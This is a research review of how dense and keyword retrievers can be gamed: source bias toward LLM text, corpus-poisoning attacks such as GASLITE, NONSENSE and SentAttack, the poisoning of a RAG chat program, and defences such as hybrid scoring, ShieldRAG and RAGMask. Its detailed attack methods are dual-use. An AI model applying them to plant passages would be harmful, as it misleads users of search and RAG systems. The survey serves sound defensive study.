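An author could gain without any strategy if rankers favored the way language models write. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) first reported this effect, which they called source bias, in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*. They found that neural retrievers tended to rank a passage written by a language model above a human-written passage with the same meaning.

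Dai and colleagues suggested that retrievers can match text by language models more easily because it has a more focused meaning and less noise. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) instead attributed this advantage to perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Language models write predictable text, which retrievers overrate according to this explanation.

Later work traced the preference for LLM-written text mainly to training. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) merged human passages with versions rewritten by Llama 2 and scored how well each group ranked, from 0 to 100 for the top result. On SciFact, Contriever without any training on relevance labels favoured the human versions, by 27.7 to 22.7. After training on MS MARCO, it favoured Llama's versions, by 31.0 to 24.0. The preference also reversed on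 Natural Questions. Xion and Nejdl also measured predictability with the retrievers' own networks and found that it agreed with relevance little better than chance, which weakens the perplexity explanation.

*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* reports a broader test of 13 retrievers on 14 collections. Five retrievers trained on relevance labels favoured the language model's passages on nearly every collection. General-purpose embedding models, which are closer to what a builder would choose today, gave mixed results. GTE favoured the language model's text on 13 of the 14 collections, but E5 favoured human text on 10 and BCE on 12. Many of these preferences were small.

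The proposed cause is that the passages people mark as relevant in MS MARCO are more fluent, and use slightly rarer words, than the rest of the collection. A retriever trained on them learns to reward those features, which text by language models shares. For individual passages, though, the link between fluency and score was very weak, with correlations between perplexity and score of −0.03 to −0.02. Developers can reduce the preference by choosing negatives as fluent as the positives, or by removing the part of the embedding that tracks the difference.

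Whether a chatbot's rewording helps a page depends on which embedding model the search engine uses, and authors rarely know that. They can easily test a rewording, but their competitors can do the same.

Keyword rankers instead tend to favour human text, at least when people write the queries. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, compared human documents with Llama 3 rewrites of them on eight collections. On a scale from −1 (the ranking favours only the language model's text) to 1 (it favours only human text), BM25 scored between 0.04 and 0.37 with human queries. When GPT-4 reworded the queries, its scores fell to between −0.04 and 0.19.

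Huang and colleagues attribute this to vocabulary. Language models use more synonyms for the same idea than people do, so their documents repeat the searcher's words less often. BM25's preference had a correlation of 0.95 with how closely a collection's vocabulary matched that of the queries. BM25 therefore doesn't favor human authors as such, and its apparent resistance to chatbot rewriting weakens when an AI assistant writes the query. An author can presumably also overcome that resistance by telling the chatbot to keep the words that searchers use.

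## What machine-optimised text does to dense retrievers

Anyone who can run an embedding model can find text that ranks near the top for most queries on a chosen topic, even if the text answers none of them. The same text almost always fails on a different model. Researchers found this between 2023 and 2026 by planting such texts in collections of up to millions of passages, a technique called corpus poisoning. The term also covers simpler methods, such as planting text with queries pasted into it, which Tamber and Lin tested, but in the work described here a program chooses the words.

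### Aiming at the centre of a topic

A shop that sells ibuprofen wants to reach everyone who asks about the drug, but can't know how each of them will word the question. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, dealt with this problem by collecting sample queries and searching for the passage with the highest average similarity to them:

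a* = argmax over a of (1/|Q|) × sum over q in Q of E_q(q) · E_p(a)

Here Q is the set of sample queries, |Q| is the number of queries in it, E_q and E_p are the networks that embed queries and passages, and "argmax" means the text a that makes the expression largest.

The average of several dot products with one vector equals the dot product of that vector with the average of the others. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, therefore used a shorter form:

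a* = argmax over a of c · E_p(a), where c = (1/|Q|) × sum over q in Q of E_q(q)

The vector c is the centre of the sample queries. The attacker computes it once, so using more sample queries doesn't slow the search. The formula doesn't include the other passages in the collection, so the attacker doesn't need to read them. It also has no term for whether the text makes sense.

The invented two-number vectors from earlier show how closely a single passage can match several queries. Suppose "ibuprofen side effects" has the vector (0.8, 0.6) and "is ibuprofen safe" has (0.6, 0.8). Their centre is (0.7, 0.7), and a passage whose vector points that way has a cosine of 0.99 with both. If the attacker also wants to match "buy ibuprofen", at (1, 0), the centre moves to (0.80, 0.47). A passage whose vector points that way has cosines of 0.99, 0.92 and 0.86 with the three queries, in that order, averaging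 0.93.

When all the vectors have length 1, the highest possible average similarity equals the length of the centre, which is also 0.93 here. The centre is long when the queries share a topic, because their vectors point in similar directions. Vectors for unrelated queries partly cancel out, and no passage can be close to all of them. For broad targets, Zhong and colleagues group similar sample queries and make one passage for each group.

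Computing the centre is easy, but finding words whose embedding lies near it is much harder, because text can't change by small amounts as numbers can. The programs use the white-box method of swapping tokens, guided by the gradient (how the score responds to small changes in the input).

### Ten passages among millions

Zhong and colleagues generated 50-token passages and added them to the 2.6 million passages that go with Natural Questions. They then measured how often at least one added passage ranked in the top 20 for queries that had not been used to generate the passages. With Contriever, this happened for 84% of queries when they added one passage and 98% when they added ten. Retrievers trained on relevance labels were less vulnerable. With the model of Karpukhin and colleagues, the rate was only 4% for ten passages and 19% for fifty. With 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the collection,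 the rate was at least 50% on every model.

The passages for Contriever also worked on other subjects. Fifty passages made from Natural Questions reached the top 20 for 94% of questions in a collection about finance.

A spammer needs a passage to carry a message as well as rank highly. When Zhong and colleagues began each passage with a fixed conspiracy claim and optimised only the rest, ten passages were still enough to reach the top 20 for 60% of queries on Contriever.

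Contriever is an unusually easy target because it ranks by the dot product without first scaling vectors to length 1, so a passage with a very long vector can score well for many queries at once. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's example, which uses a version of Contriever trained on MS MARCO, the best genuine passage for a query about a film cowboy's horse scored 1.97, the query's own text scored 2.36, and the optimised passage scored 4.29. Systems that use cosine similarity avoid this problem, so the figures from the many studies that relied on Contriever overstate the danger to them.

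Ben-Tov and Sharif tested nine models with GASLITE, a stronger search program. Each passage opened with a fixed message, usually a negative statement about the topic, followed by 100 optimised tokens. They made passages for eight topics, such as Harry Potter, mortgages and sandwiches, using half of each topic's MS MARCO queries and keeping the other half for testing. They also tried to cover all topics at once, using a sample of 25,000 queries. The table shows the percentage of test queries for which a planted passage ranked in the top ten of 8.8 million passages.

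| Model | Similarity | 1 passage, one topic | 10 passages, one topic | 100 passages, all topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | dot product | 99.9 | 100 | 93.6 |
| Contriever-MS | dot product | 99.2 | 99.9 | 53.9 |
| Arctic-embed | cosine | 51.4 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| E5 | cosine | 42.6 | 70.4 | 9.5 |
| ANCE | dot product | 29.2 | 61.0 | 12.9 |
| MPNet, dot-product version | dot product | 24.7 | 55.6 | 5.7 |
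| GTR-T5 | cosine | 17.0 | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| MiniLM | cosine | 12.4 | 37.9 | 0.9 |
| MPNet, cosine version | cosine | 5.0 | 26.5 | 0.5 |

Even on the most resistant model, ten passages reached the top ten for a quarter of the queries on a topic. Ben-Tov and Sharif also calculated how well a passage exactly at each centre would do, and GASLITE achieved most of that on every model. A better search program would therefore gain little on a single topic, and the differences in the table come mainly from the models.

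When the attacker knew the exact query, GASLITE put its passage first for all 50 test queries on all nine models. Filling the space after the message with the query reached the top ten for 31% to 96% of them, depending on the model. When the target was a whole topic, a passage filled with sample queries reached the top ten for none of the test queries on eight of the models and for 16% on Contriever. GASLITE's main advantage over pasting is therefore that it covers queries whose wording the attacker hasn't seen.

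In a test closer to ordinary SEO, Ben-Tov and Sharif invented a phone brand. They used a language model to write 150 questions that a phone buyer might ask, and added 200 passages promoting real brands to the MS MARCO collection. Their advertisement for the invented brand said that the phone deleted its owner's most important photos. Ten plain copies of this advertisement never reached E5's top ten results. With optimised text attached, the copies reached the top ten for 76% of the test questions, about as often as the collection's roughly 115,000 passages that mentioned the iPhone.

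They also uploaded the seven Harry Potter books to OpenWebUI, a chat program that retrieves text with MiniLM by default, and hid ten passages from the earlier tests in the first book. The program split the books in its own way, which sometimes merged a planted passage with the surrounding story. A planted passage still reached the top three results for 13 of 20 questions about Harry, compared with one of 20 for the message alone. Seven of the 20 answers became negative about him.

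### Newer and larger models

Most of these retrievers are small networks of a type that predates chatbots. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) tested six newer ones built on large language models, along with Contriever and BGE-M3. They had full access to each model and followed Zhong and colleagues' approach, using 50-token passages aimed at queries on all subjects. The table gives the percentage of test queries with a planted passage in the top 20, first with 10 passages planted and then, after the slash, with 50. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one article.

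| Retriever | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 78.8 / 94.8 | 49.0 / 89.3 | 94.4 / 99.5 |
| BGE-M3 | 6.3 / 21.2 | 0.6 / 6.1 | 22.7 / 55.0 |
| Linq | 4.5 / 14.8 | 0.0 / 0.7 | 15.6 / 43.8 |
| DIVER | 10.6 / 20.7 | 5.6 / 8.4 | 3.7 / 13.5 |
| ReasonEmbed | 5.4 / 11.9 | 5.4 / 10.1 | 8.7 / 24.1 |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 1.3 / 5.2 | 0.0 / 0.3 | 0.8 / 11.0 |
| ReasonIR | 0.8 / 3.8 | 0.0 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.7 |
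| GTE | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

These figures, including the reassuring ones for GTE and ReasonIR, depend on the attack. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's experiments, the method of Zhong and colleagues was much weaker than GASLITE. With one passage per topic, it reached the top ten for 17% of queries on E5 and 0.2% on GTR-T5, compared with 43% and 17% for GASLITE. Li and colleagues also aimed at all subjects at once, which is the hardest kind of target. When Ben-Tov and Sharif used GASLITE to target single topics, the smallest Qwen3 embedding model was about as vulnerable as the average older model, and Stella, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, was slightly more resistant. The zeros for GTE therefore mean that one method failed, and nobody knows why, because GTE's developers haven't published the details of its training.

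Within a model family, larger retrievers seem to resist attack better. On HotpotQA, 50 planted passages reached the top 20 for 25% of queries with the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and for 11% with the 8-billion model. On Natural Questions, the middle-sized model did slightly better than the largest. Li and colleagues cite a study of older, encoder-only retrievers (Liu and colleagues, 2025) in which accuracy and robustness could both improve with size, though not always steadily. If this pattern holds more widely, builders don't have to choose between accuracy and resistance to attack, but three sizes of one model are weak evidence.

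Another possible factor is how widely a model spreads its embeddings. In E5, two randomly chosen texts already have a high cosine similarity, whereas MiniLM spreads texts over many directions. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that cosine models tended to be easier to attack when their embeddings were less spread out. Li and colleagues found the same tendency on MS MARCO, with a correlation of 0.91 between the average similarity of random passages and the attack's success, although they tested only seven models. They also retrained the smallest Qwen3 model to spread its embeddings more widely. The embeddings did spread, but the model's results didn't become consistently more stable when the queries were reworded. They didn't report whether the retraining helped against planted passages.

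### What the attacker has to know about the model

The tests so far were white-box attacks, in which the attacker has a copy of the model. That is plausible because many products use published models. The attack on OpenWebUI required only knowing that it uses MiniLM. But a company like Exa trains its own model and doesn't release it.

Passages made for one model seldom work on another. Zhong and colleagues measured success rates below 0.5% between similar models, such as Contriever and the version of it trained on MS MARCO, and zero between different families. Li and colleagues tried every pairing of their eight models on three question sets, using 50 passages, and every rate was below 1%. Nearly every attack made for Contriever had fooled it, but passages made for the other models almost never did. Replacing a search engine's embedding model would presumably make existing planted passages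 useless.

An attacker may still succeed without a copy of the model if its owner lets them run it. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, a software framework for this kind of search, tested this on text-embedding-3-small, a proprietary OpenAI model whose interface returns the embedding of any text a customer sends. The attacker can compute a text's similarity to the centre from its embedding and, having no gradient, find improvements by trying random changes. Ten passages planted among eight million reached the top ten for between 72% and 76% of 62 unseen queries about Harry Potter, both on this model and on E5, which they attacked with gradients.

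So keeping a model's weights secret does little to protect it if anyone can buy its embeddings. The evidence comes from one topic and one proprietary model, but a builder who discloses which commercial embedding service they use may be about as exposed as one who uses a free model.

The attack in *NONSENSE* (Gupta, 2026) uses even less information, since it relies only on the similarity score between a query and a text. It starts with 256 characters of punctuation and spaces, changes one character at a time, and keeps each change that raises the score. It rejects any string that contains a word from the query. The resulting strings look like random symbols and contain almost no English words.

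Gupta tested this on five embedding models and seven collections, with 256 queries for each combination. The nonsense strings had a higher average score than the best relevant passages in 32 of the 35 combinations. In 28 of them, the median string ranked first in the whole collection. With E5, the string outscored the best relevant passage for 92% to 99% of queries. The strings did worst with BGE-M3 on ArguAna, a collection of arguments whose queries are long passages, where they outscored the best relevant passage for 19% of queries. Random strings of the same length almost never did.

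Each string works for a single query, and the collections were small, with 3,600 to 58,000 documents. A run of 256 queries took only about two hours on one data-centre graphics processor, or roughly 30 seconds per query.

This method is hard to use on a public search engine because feedback is slow and limited. Each of Gupta's strings took up to 50,000 attempts, with a score after every one. A site owner would have to publish each version, wait for the engine to crawl and index it, and then check whether its position had changed. Small gains would be invisible unless the page overtook another.

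*SentAttack* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) works around this by training a substitute for the retriever. It sends queries to the target system, records the ten documents that come back, and sends those documents back as further queries. It then trains the substitute model to reproduce the rankings, so the attacker can run as many trials as they like on it. To raise a chosen page's ranking, the program attaches a document typical of what the engine returns for the query, then swaps words for synonyms.

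The researchers tested the attack on pages from MS MARCO's document collection, against a retriever they had trained themselves. Pages that started between 101st and 200th place reached the top ten in 55% of attempts, and pages that started below 1,000th place did so in 35%. On a mixture of starting positions, the attack succeeded in 35.2% of attempts when made with a substitute model and 38.8% when made with the real one.

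So an attacker who knows almost nothing about the model can still attack it almost as well if they can train a good substitute. It is unclear whether this is possible for the newest retrievers. Li and colleagues decided against training substitutes for their large models because of the cost, and because a poor substitute would make a model look safer than it is. A commercial engine could also notice and block an account that sends it thousands of whole documents as queries.

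One of the comparison methods in Wei and colleagues' experiment needs no software. It overwrites part of a page with words from the query, as in the old spam techniques that Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina catalogued. This moved 38% of the pages ranked 101–200 into the top ten, more than two thirds of the rate for the full attack, but only 15% of the pages that started below 1,000th place. An SEO practitioner whose page is already close to the top ten may therefore see little reason to use a substitute model.

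### Narrow topics and short lists

The GASLITE results show that, on most models, it is hard to get a few passages to rank for queries on every subject. This gives searchers little protection from SEO, because a shop only needs to appear for queries from people who might buy something, and those fall within the kind of narrow topic on which ten passages work well. The attacker doesn't need a log of real searches either, since the attack for the invented phone brand succeeded with sample questions from a language model.

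Some of that success comes from test queries that resemble the samples. When Ben-Tov and Sharif kept only the 30% of test queries least similar to the samples, the success rate on E5 fell from 64% to 57% for the iPhone topic and from 72% to 59% for mortgages.

An attack's measured success depends on how high a page must rank to count. Wei and colleagues object that many earlier attacks assumed a list of 1,000 candidates, whereas a system that feeds a language model typically passes on five to ten. A page ranked 400th would count as a success in the first case but would never reach the language model in the second. In the GASLITE experiments, ten passages on one topic reached the top 100 for nearly all test queries on every retriever, but reached the top ten for only 27% on the most resistant one.

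The criticism applies to some of Wei and colleagues' own results. They used a top-ten cutoff for long documents, but for short passages they report how often the attack reached the top 100 and the top 1,000. From the easiest starting positions, it did so 51% and 93% of the time, respectively, so it would have succeeded far less often on an engine that returns ten results.

Many systems also rerank their candidates, which further reduces the attacks' success. Wei and colleagues passed their successful long documents to a neural reranker in lists of 100. Documents from the easiest starting positions ranked 64th on average, with 13.5% in the top ten, while those from the hardest ranked 90th on average, with 4.9% in the top ten. Wei and colleagues had optimised the text against the retriever alone, so an attacker who also had a copy of the reranker might do better. MiniLM's reranker, a different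 model from the MiniLM retriever, also scored the relevant passage above Gupta's nonsense strings in 94% of pairs.

ColBERT, which keeps a vector for every token, is also harder to fool, but not immune. In Zhong and colleagues' test, 50 passages of 50 tokens reached its top 20 for 12% of queries, and passages of 250 tokens did so for 20%. Gupta's strings scored lower on average than the best relevant passages on five of the seven collections.

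### Gibberish and fluent text

Like the scrambled passages in Tamber and Lin's tests, a page of symbols drives visitors away, and filters can detect it. Most optimised passages have very high perplexity, so a search engine can discard text that is much less predictable than its ordinary pages.

Ben-Tov and Sharif found that this filter stopped the normal version of GASLITE. They then added a penalty for unpredictable text to the objective and attacked E5 again. The new passages had about the same perplexity as ordinary ones and kept most of their success after filtering, but they were only loosely fluent. One about sandwiches begins by complaining that they are boring, then moves on to dessert fillings and French dip in sentences that nearly make sense. A person would notice this, and so might a language model that a search engine used to check its pages.

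Wei and colleagues' sentence-level attack produces more readable text because it attaches a real document to the page and changes only some of that document's words. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated the fluency of 32 examples at 3.8 out of 5 on average. The attached document is usually about the searcher's question, so the attack resembles ordinary content copying more than it resembles an attack with nonsense. It can still mislead people if the original part of the page is an advertisement or a false claim.

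Readability matters less when a language model reads the results and the user sees only its answer. In the Harry Potter test, the chat program's interface hid the retrieved passages, so a user saw a negative answer but not the gibberish that had led to it. These texts are therefore more useful to someone who wants a brand to appear in AI-written answers than to someone who wants website visitors.

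Optimising a passage takes modest computing power. When Ben-Tov and Sharif compared programs that search for such text, they gave each one 4,000 seconds per passage on a gaming graphics card. Ten passages would take about 11 hours. Their code is public, as is that of Zhong and colleagues, and TROPT packages many such methods behind one interface, so the skill required is falling. For now, the ordinary practitioner's main difficulty is finding out which model a search engine uses, which few owners of commercial engines disclose.

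### Why the same search doesn't work on BM25

Gradient search needs a score that depends on learned numbers for each token. BM25 uses no such numbers, and it gives a score of zero to any text that contains none of the query's words. For this reason, Li and colleagues left BM25 out of their attack. The passages that Zhong and colleagues made to attack Contriever never reached BM25's top 20, and BM25 ranked only 1.9% of Gupta's strings first.

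Zhong and colleagues also tried to optimise passages for BM25 directly by maximising their average score over a group of queries. The resulting passages repeated a single common word, such as "what", 50 times. None reached the top 20 for any query, and the researchers concluded that keyword retrieval is robust to their attack.

That conclusion overstates how well BM25 resists gaming. With k1 = 1.2 and a passage of average length, the fiftieth "what" adds about 0.001 of the word's rarity weight. Replacing it with a different word from the sample queries would add that word's full weight for every query that contains it. A passage of 50 different query words would therefore score much higher on average than the one the program found. The test shows that this search did badly on BM25, but it is weak evidence of what a better search could do.

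BM25 does no better than embeddings when the attacker knows the query. As a control, Gupta tried the simplest attack on a single query, which was to fill a text with repeated query words and plant it in SciFact. BM25 ranked the text first for 98.8% of queries, and all three embedding models in the test also ranked it first on average.

The two kinds of retrieval differ more when the attacker wants to rank for a whole topic. With an embedding model, a few optimised passages can rank for queries the attacker hasn't seen, because questions about one subject have similar vectors whatever their wording. With BM25, the attacker has to guess the searchers' words, and genuine pages on the topic already contain most of the obvious ones. That should make BM25 harder to poison with ten passages, but no one has tested a topic-wide attack on it. A spammer who isn't limited to ten passages can publish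 a separate page for each likely query.

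## Keyword and embedding retrieval tested side by side and combined

In direct comparisons, BM25 has resisted planted text about as well as embeddings, or slightly better. An engine that ranks by both scores can keep out text optimised only for the embedding score. But in the one experiment where the attacker optimised for both scores, the planted documents reached the results every time.

### Seven attacks on product listings

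Sung and colleagues found that pasted queries did almost the same damage under BM25 as under a small embedding model. In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of retriever on a wider range of attacks. They edited Amazon product listings one at a time to make an AI shopping assistant recommend the edited listing. The assistant retrieved listings with either BM25 or BGE-large, and a language model then reordered the top ten. They tested seven kinds of edit, each on listings that started in sixth place and on listings that started in tenth, for a total of 14 conditions. The two retrievers had 55 queries in common.

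In most conditions the choice of retriever made no clear difference. Across all 14 conditions, the edited listings tended to do better under embeddings (one-sided p = 0.003). Nearly all of this difference came from one attack, CORE-reason, in which a language model writes shopping advice that ends up recommending the product. Listings edited this way ranked about 2.2 places higher under embeddings than under BM25 and reached the top five about 20 percentage points more often.

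The evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. The method that combines the 14 results normally assumes they are independent, but they all come from the same 55 queries. CORE-reason also fails a strict test by itself, because its smallest p-value is 0.005 and a standard correction for 14 tests would require 0.0036. Each retriever also had its own ranking, so the product listed sixth for a query could differ between retrievers.

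### Documents that are close in meaning but wrong

*BM25 Wins at Scale* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gap. Its benchmark imitates the files of a fictional company, with 500 questions and about 512,000 documents such as emails, tickets and wiki pages. The smallest version has 1,144 documents, including all those that answer the questions and 99 that look relevant to questions with no answer. It also includes 326 traps, which cover the right subject but give the wrong version, date or decision. The larger versions add ordinary documents to these.

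A language model answered each question from the five best passages. The table gives scores out of 100, which count an answer's completeness only if the answer is correct.

| Documents | BM25 | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| 1,144 | 74.7 | 58.1 |
| 21,614 | 64.9 | 44.2 |
| 131,876 | 55.2 | 36.0 |
| 511,959 | 50.5 | 29.9 |

Nobody optimised the traps against either system. For each question, Wang and colleagues took BM25's top ten documents and ten more that an embedding model picked from BM25's top 200, and a language model kept the ones that were on topic but wrong. If anything, this procedure puts BM25 at a disadvantage, because every trap was already in its top 200. In a later check on 90 questions, an embedding search over the whole collection shared an average of only 1.2 documents per question with the original embedding candidates, and it turned up 115 traps of its own.

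BM25 also led when the researchers reworded the questions (63.9 to 51.8 on the smallest collection) and when the language model received ten passages instead of five (83.0 to 70.0).

Wang and colleagues attribute the result to the questions, which contain exact names and terms that the traps often lack. If someone asks about version 3.2 of a policy, BM25 gives extra weight to documents that contain "3.2", whereas the embeddings of two versions of the same policy are nearly identical. This is a weakness of embeddings, but we can learn little from it about SEO, because whoever wrote an outdated memo wasn't trying to rank, while a spammer would simply add "3.2" to the page. Every version of the collection contains the traps, so the scores don't show how much of BM25's lead is due to the traps. The embedding model was the smallest in the Qwen3 family, and a larger one might have narrowed the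 gap.

### Why a text must satisfy two unlike scores

Passages that a program optimises for an embedding model almost never rank under BM25, and hybrid retrieval turns this into a defence. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, tested a hybrid that adds the two scores:

score = α × v + (1 − α) × b

Here v is the embedding similarity and b is the BM25 score. The system rescales both for each query so that the best document gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The operator chooses α, the weight on embeddings.

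Suppose the best genuine page for a query has v = 0.9 and b = 0.8. An attacker has raised a planted text's v to the maximum of 1, but the text contains few of the query's words, so its b is 0.1. The last column shows the b that the planted text would need to tie with the genuine page.

| α | Genuine page | Planted text | b needed to draw level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.90 | 1.00 | none |
| 0.7 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
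| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 0.3 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.76 |

Even a 30% weight on keywords puts the genuine page first. The attacker can't make up the difference by optimising harder, because v is already at its maximum.

Reciprocal rank fusion has a similar effect, because a planted page that ranks first on the embedding list but is missing from the keyword list gets only 1/61, or 0.0164 points. In the earlier Exa example, which merges 50 embedding results with 30 keyword results, any page on both lists gets at least 1/110 + 1/90, or 0.0202 points, and so outranks the planted page. The planted page can still reach the top ten if fewer than ten pages appear on both lists.

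Engines compute keyword and embedding scores differently, but both scores are high for a copy of the query. A hybrid would therefore presumably have let through the pasted queries that reached the top ten under both of Sung and colleagues' retrievers, although they didn't test one.

### What happened to the hybrid under attack

Thornton planted pairs of documents in a collection of 67,941 questions and answers from a security forum. In each pair, one document read like ordinary advice on a subject such as logging in to company systems, and the other added harmful instructions. A program changed up to 15% of each document's tokens, partly to raise its embedding similarity to a target query. An attack counted as retrieved if both documents reached the top five results.

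With embeddings alone, 19 of 50 attacks succeeded at this stage. With the hybrid, none did, whether α was 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3. Thornton also added keywords to the documents in 25 configurations, with keywords making up 1% to 15% of the text, and none of these got both documents into the results.

The hybrid didn't block the same kind of attack on a sample of 2,000 Wikipedia articles. It retrieved both documents in all 25 attacks at every value of α, including those that gave BM25 most of the weight. Thornton counts these attacks as failed because the documents also appeared for most unrelated queries, but the hybrid still let them in. The sample probably contained hardly anything on how to get around a company login, so the planted documents had no serious competitor on either score. A hybrid can protect a query only if the collection holds genuine pages that match the query in both words and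 meaning.

Thornton then gave the attacker a program that optimised for both scores. It added a term for the query's words to the objective and favoured those words when choosing replacements. The finished documents contained all the query's words and had embedding similarities of 0.81 to 0.84.

| α | Both documents retrieved | Retrieved and stealthy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 25 of 25 | 5 of 25 |
| 0.5 | 25 of 25 | 9 of 25 |
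| 0.3 | 25 of 25 | 11 of 25 |

The attack success rate of 20% to 44% in Thornton's summary comes from the last column. An attack counts as a success there only if the planted documents turn up for fewer than 30% of harmless queries, so that nobody notices them. A shop that wants customers has no reason to stay hidden, so the middle column matters for SEO.

The 20% to 44% also isn't comparable with the 38% for embeddings alone, which ignores stealth. When both conditions apply, the original attack on embeddings succeeded in 3 of 50 cases, or 6%. So the informed attacker did better against the hybrid than the uninformed attacker did against embeddings, whichever measure one uses.

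Thornton's experiment shows that the second score adds little difficulty for an attacker who knows about it, because BM25's formula is public and the words it counts are the ones the searcher typed. It doesn't show that hybrids are easier to attack. Thornton tested the two-score attack on a sample of only 2,000 forum posts, where a planted document has far fewer rivals than among 67,941. The 25 attacks were five scenarios repeated five times, and Thornton didn't run the two-score program against embeddings alone.

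Search engine builders can still combine keyword and embedding scores without losing relevance, since Kahirov and colleagues found that hybrids retrieve slightly more relevant documents than embeddings alone.

### A keyword check that also rejects high scores

Thornton's hybrid never penalises a text for containing too many of the query's words. *ShieldRAG* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026), from the group that built SentAttack, describes a defence for question-answering systems that does. The defence retrieves five documents by embeddings, computes a BM25-style score for each, and keeps only those that score between −1.5 and 2.0. The lower limit is meant to remove documents that share too little with the query, and the upper limit to remove documents stuffed with the query's words.

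The system then generates a candidate answer from each remaining document, searches again for evidence on each candidate, and uses a language model to weigh the new evidence against the model's internal knowledge.

For each of 100 HotpotQA questions, Wei and colleagues planted five documents supporting the same false answer. They tested an attacker who knew the retriever and both limits. The attacker had GPT-4o rewrite the documents one at a time, giving it the new score after each attempt, until their scores fell inside the band.

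| Rewrites allowed per question | Planted documents that passed the first check | Questions answered with the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.07 | 20% |
| 1 | 1.41 | 22% |
| 5 | 1.89 | 25% |
| 10 | 2.27 | 27% |

Ten rewrites more than doubled the number of planted documents that passed the keyword check, but the false answer became only slightly more common. Without any defence, five planted documents led the same language model to give the false answer for 88% of questions. Most of ShieldRAG's protection must therefore come from its later stages. In a separate test on Natural Questions, removing the keyword check raised the rate of false answers from 5% to 12%. Letting the second search reuse the documents from the first raised it to 19%.

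The lower limit does not exclude a document with none of the query's words, because the paper's formula gives it a score of exactly 0, which is inside the band. The check can therefore pass a text that an attacker has optimised purely for embeddings, the kind that Thornton's hybrid stopped.

GPT-4o had only ten attempts in total for five documents, and it received no feedback on the system's final answers. An attacker with more attempts or with such feedback might do better.

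### Classifiers that look for inserted text

Other defences try to recognise manipulated text directly. Tamber and Lin trained BERT-based classifiers to detect the insertions they had used against embedding models, and also gave GPT-4o a more careful prompt for judging relevance. The classifiers did well on pasted queries, but less well on unrelated sentences inside relevant passages and on collections whose subjects and styles differed from their training data, such as finance questions or climate claims. Even the narrower task of spotting potentially hateful sentences proved difficult.

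A pasted query is a short phrase that repeats or fits awkwardly into the surrounding text, and the engine has the query, so it can look for a match. An advertisement in the middle of an article is harder to detect because it looks much like an aside.

The test used fixed kinds of insertion, and the attacker didn't adjust them to evade the classifiers. Tamber and Lin cite earlier work in which classifiers caught only the types of manipulation they were trained on. A spammer who learns what a classifier catches can presumably switch to another type.

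False alarms matter as much as detection because most pages are legitimate. If one page in 1,000 is manipulated, a classifier that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 900 manipulated pages and 9,990 legitimate ones in a million. More than nine in ten flagged pages would be legitimate.

Thornton gives figures at a much lower false-alarm rate. One detector compares how often a document appears for sensitive queries with how often it appears for harmless ones. When it flagged 0.01% of clean documents, or about seven on the security forum, it caught 17% of the planted documents there and 67% on Wikipedia. A second detector, which looks for rare vocabulary, was much less accurate on the forum than on Wikipedia, because terms like "bypass" and "injection" are normal in posts about security. Both detectors suit someone guarding a company's files against sabotage. They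 are less suited to catching a spammer selling ibuprofen, who uses the same vocabulary as an honest shop and targets harmless queries.

### Fluency checks

*RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess et al., 2025) measured the perplexity of several kinds of planted text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to see what a fluency filter would catch. On Natural Questions, ordinary documents scored 143. Documents with tokens optimised against Contriever scored 989, and those with tokens optimised against ANCE scored 5,726, so a filter would catch both kinds easily.

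The same attack on E5 produced documents that scored 113, making them more predictable than ordinary text. Documents with a pasted query scored 119, and fluent rewrites by a language model trained for the purpose scored 74. No cut-off could remove these without also removing most legitimate documents. Having a language model paraphrase every document before indexing worked no better, because it stopped the optimised tokens but not the pasted queries or the fluent rewrites.

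Attackers who know about fluency filters have beaten them in at least two experiments. Ben-Tov and Sharif did so with a more fluent version of GASLITE. Thornton's program accepted only documents with a GPT-2 perplexity below 100, which would pass any reasonable filter, and 38% of these attacks still got both documents into the top five in embedding retrieval.

### Testing whether a match depends on a few words

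Pathmanathan and colleagues propose two defences that change how the engine computes similarity. Both assume that the manipulation is confined to a small part of the document.

RAGPart splits each document into fragments and embeds them separately. It then averages the embeddings of every possible group of fragments, runs a search with each set of averages, and keeps the documents that appear most often in the results. With five fragments in groups of three, there are ten groups per document and ten searches per query.

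If two of the five fragments contain manipulated text, and a group misleads the search only when it includes both, then three of the ten groups mislead it and the honest documents win the vote. If the engine instead joined the text of each group's three fragments before embedding it, one manipulated fragment might be enough to mislead the search, and nine of the ten groups contain at least one. With three manipulated fragments, seven groups include two or more, and the honest documents can lose. RAGPart thus protects against a page with a manipulated paragraph but not against a typical SEO article, in which every paragraph targets the query.

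RAGMask takes the documents that a first search returns, hides a few tokens at a time, and recomputes each document's similarity to the query. It deletes any tokens that sharply lower the similarity when hidden, then ranks the documents again. This works against a query pasted into a page, because the pasted text accounts for the score. It should also lower the rank of an honest page that answers the question in one sentence and discusses other things in the rest.

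Pathmanathan and colleagues tested RAGPart and RAGMask on Natural Questions and a finance collection, using four embedding models and four kinds of attack, including pasted queries and fluent rewrites. Both methods made every attack less successful. RAGPart reduced attack success slightly more, while RAGMask did less damage to ordinary searches but took more computing power.

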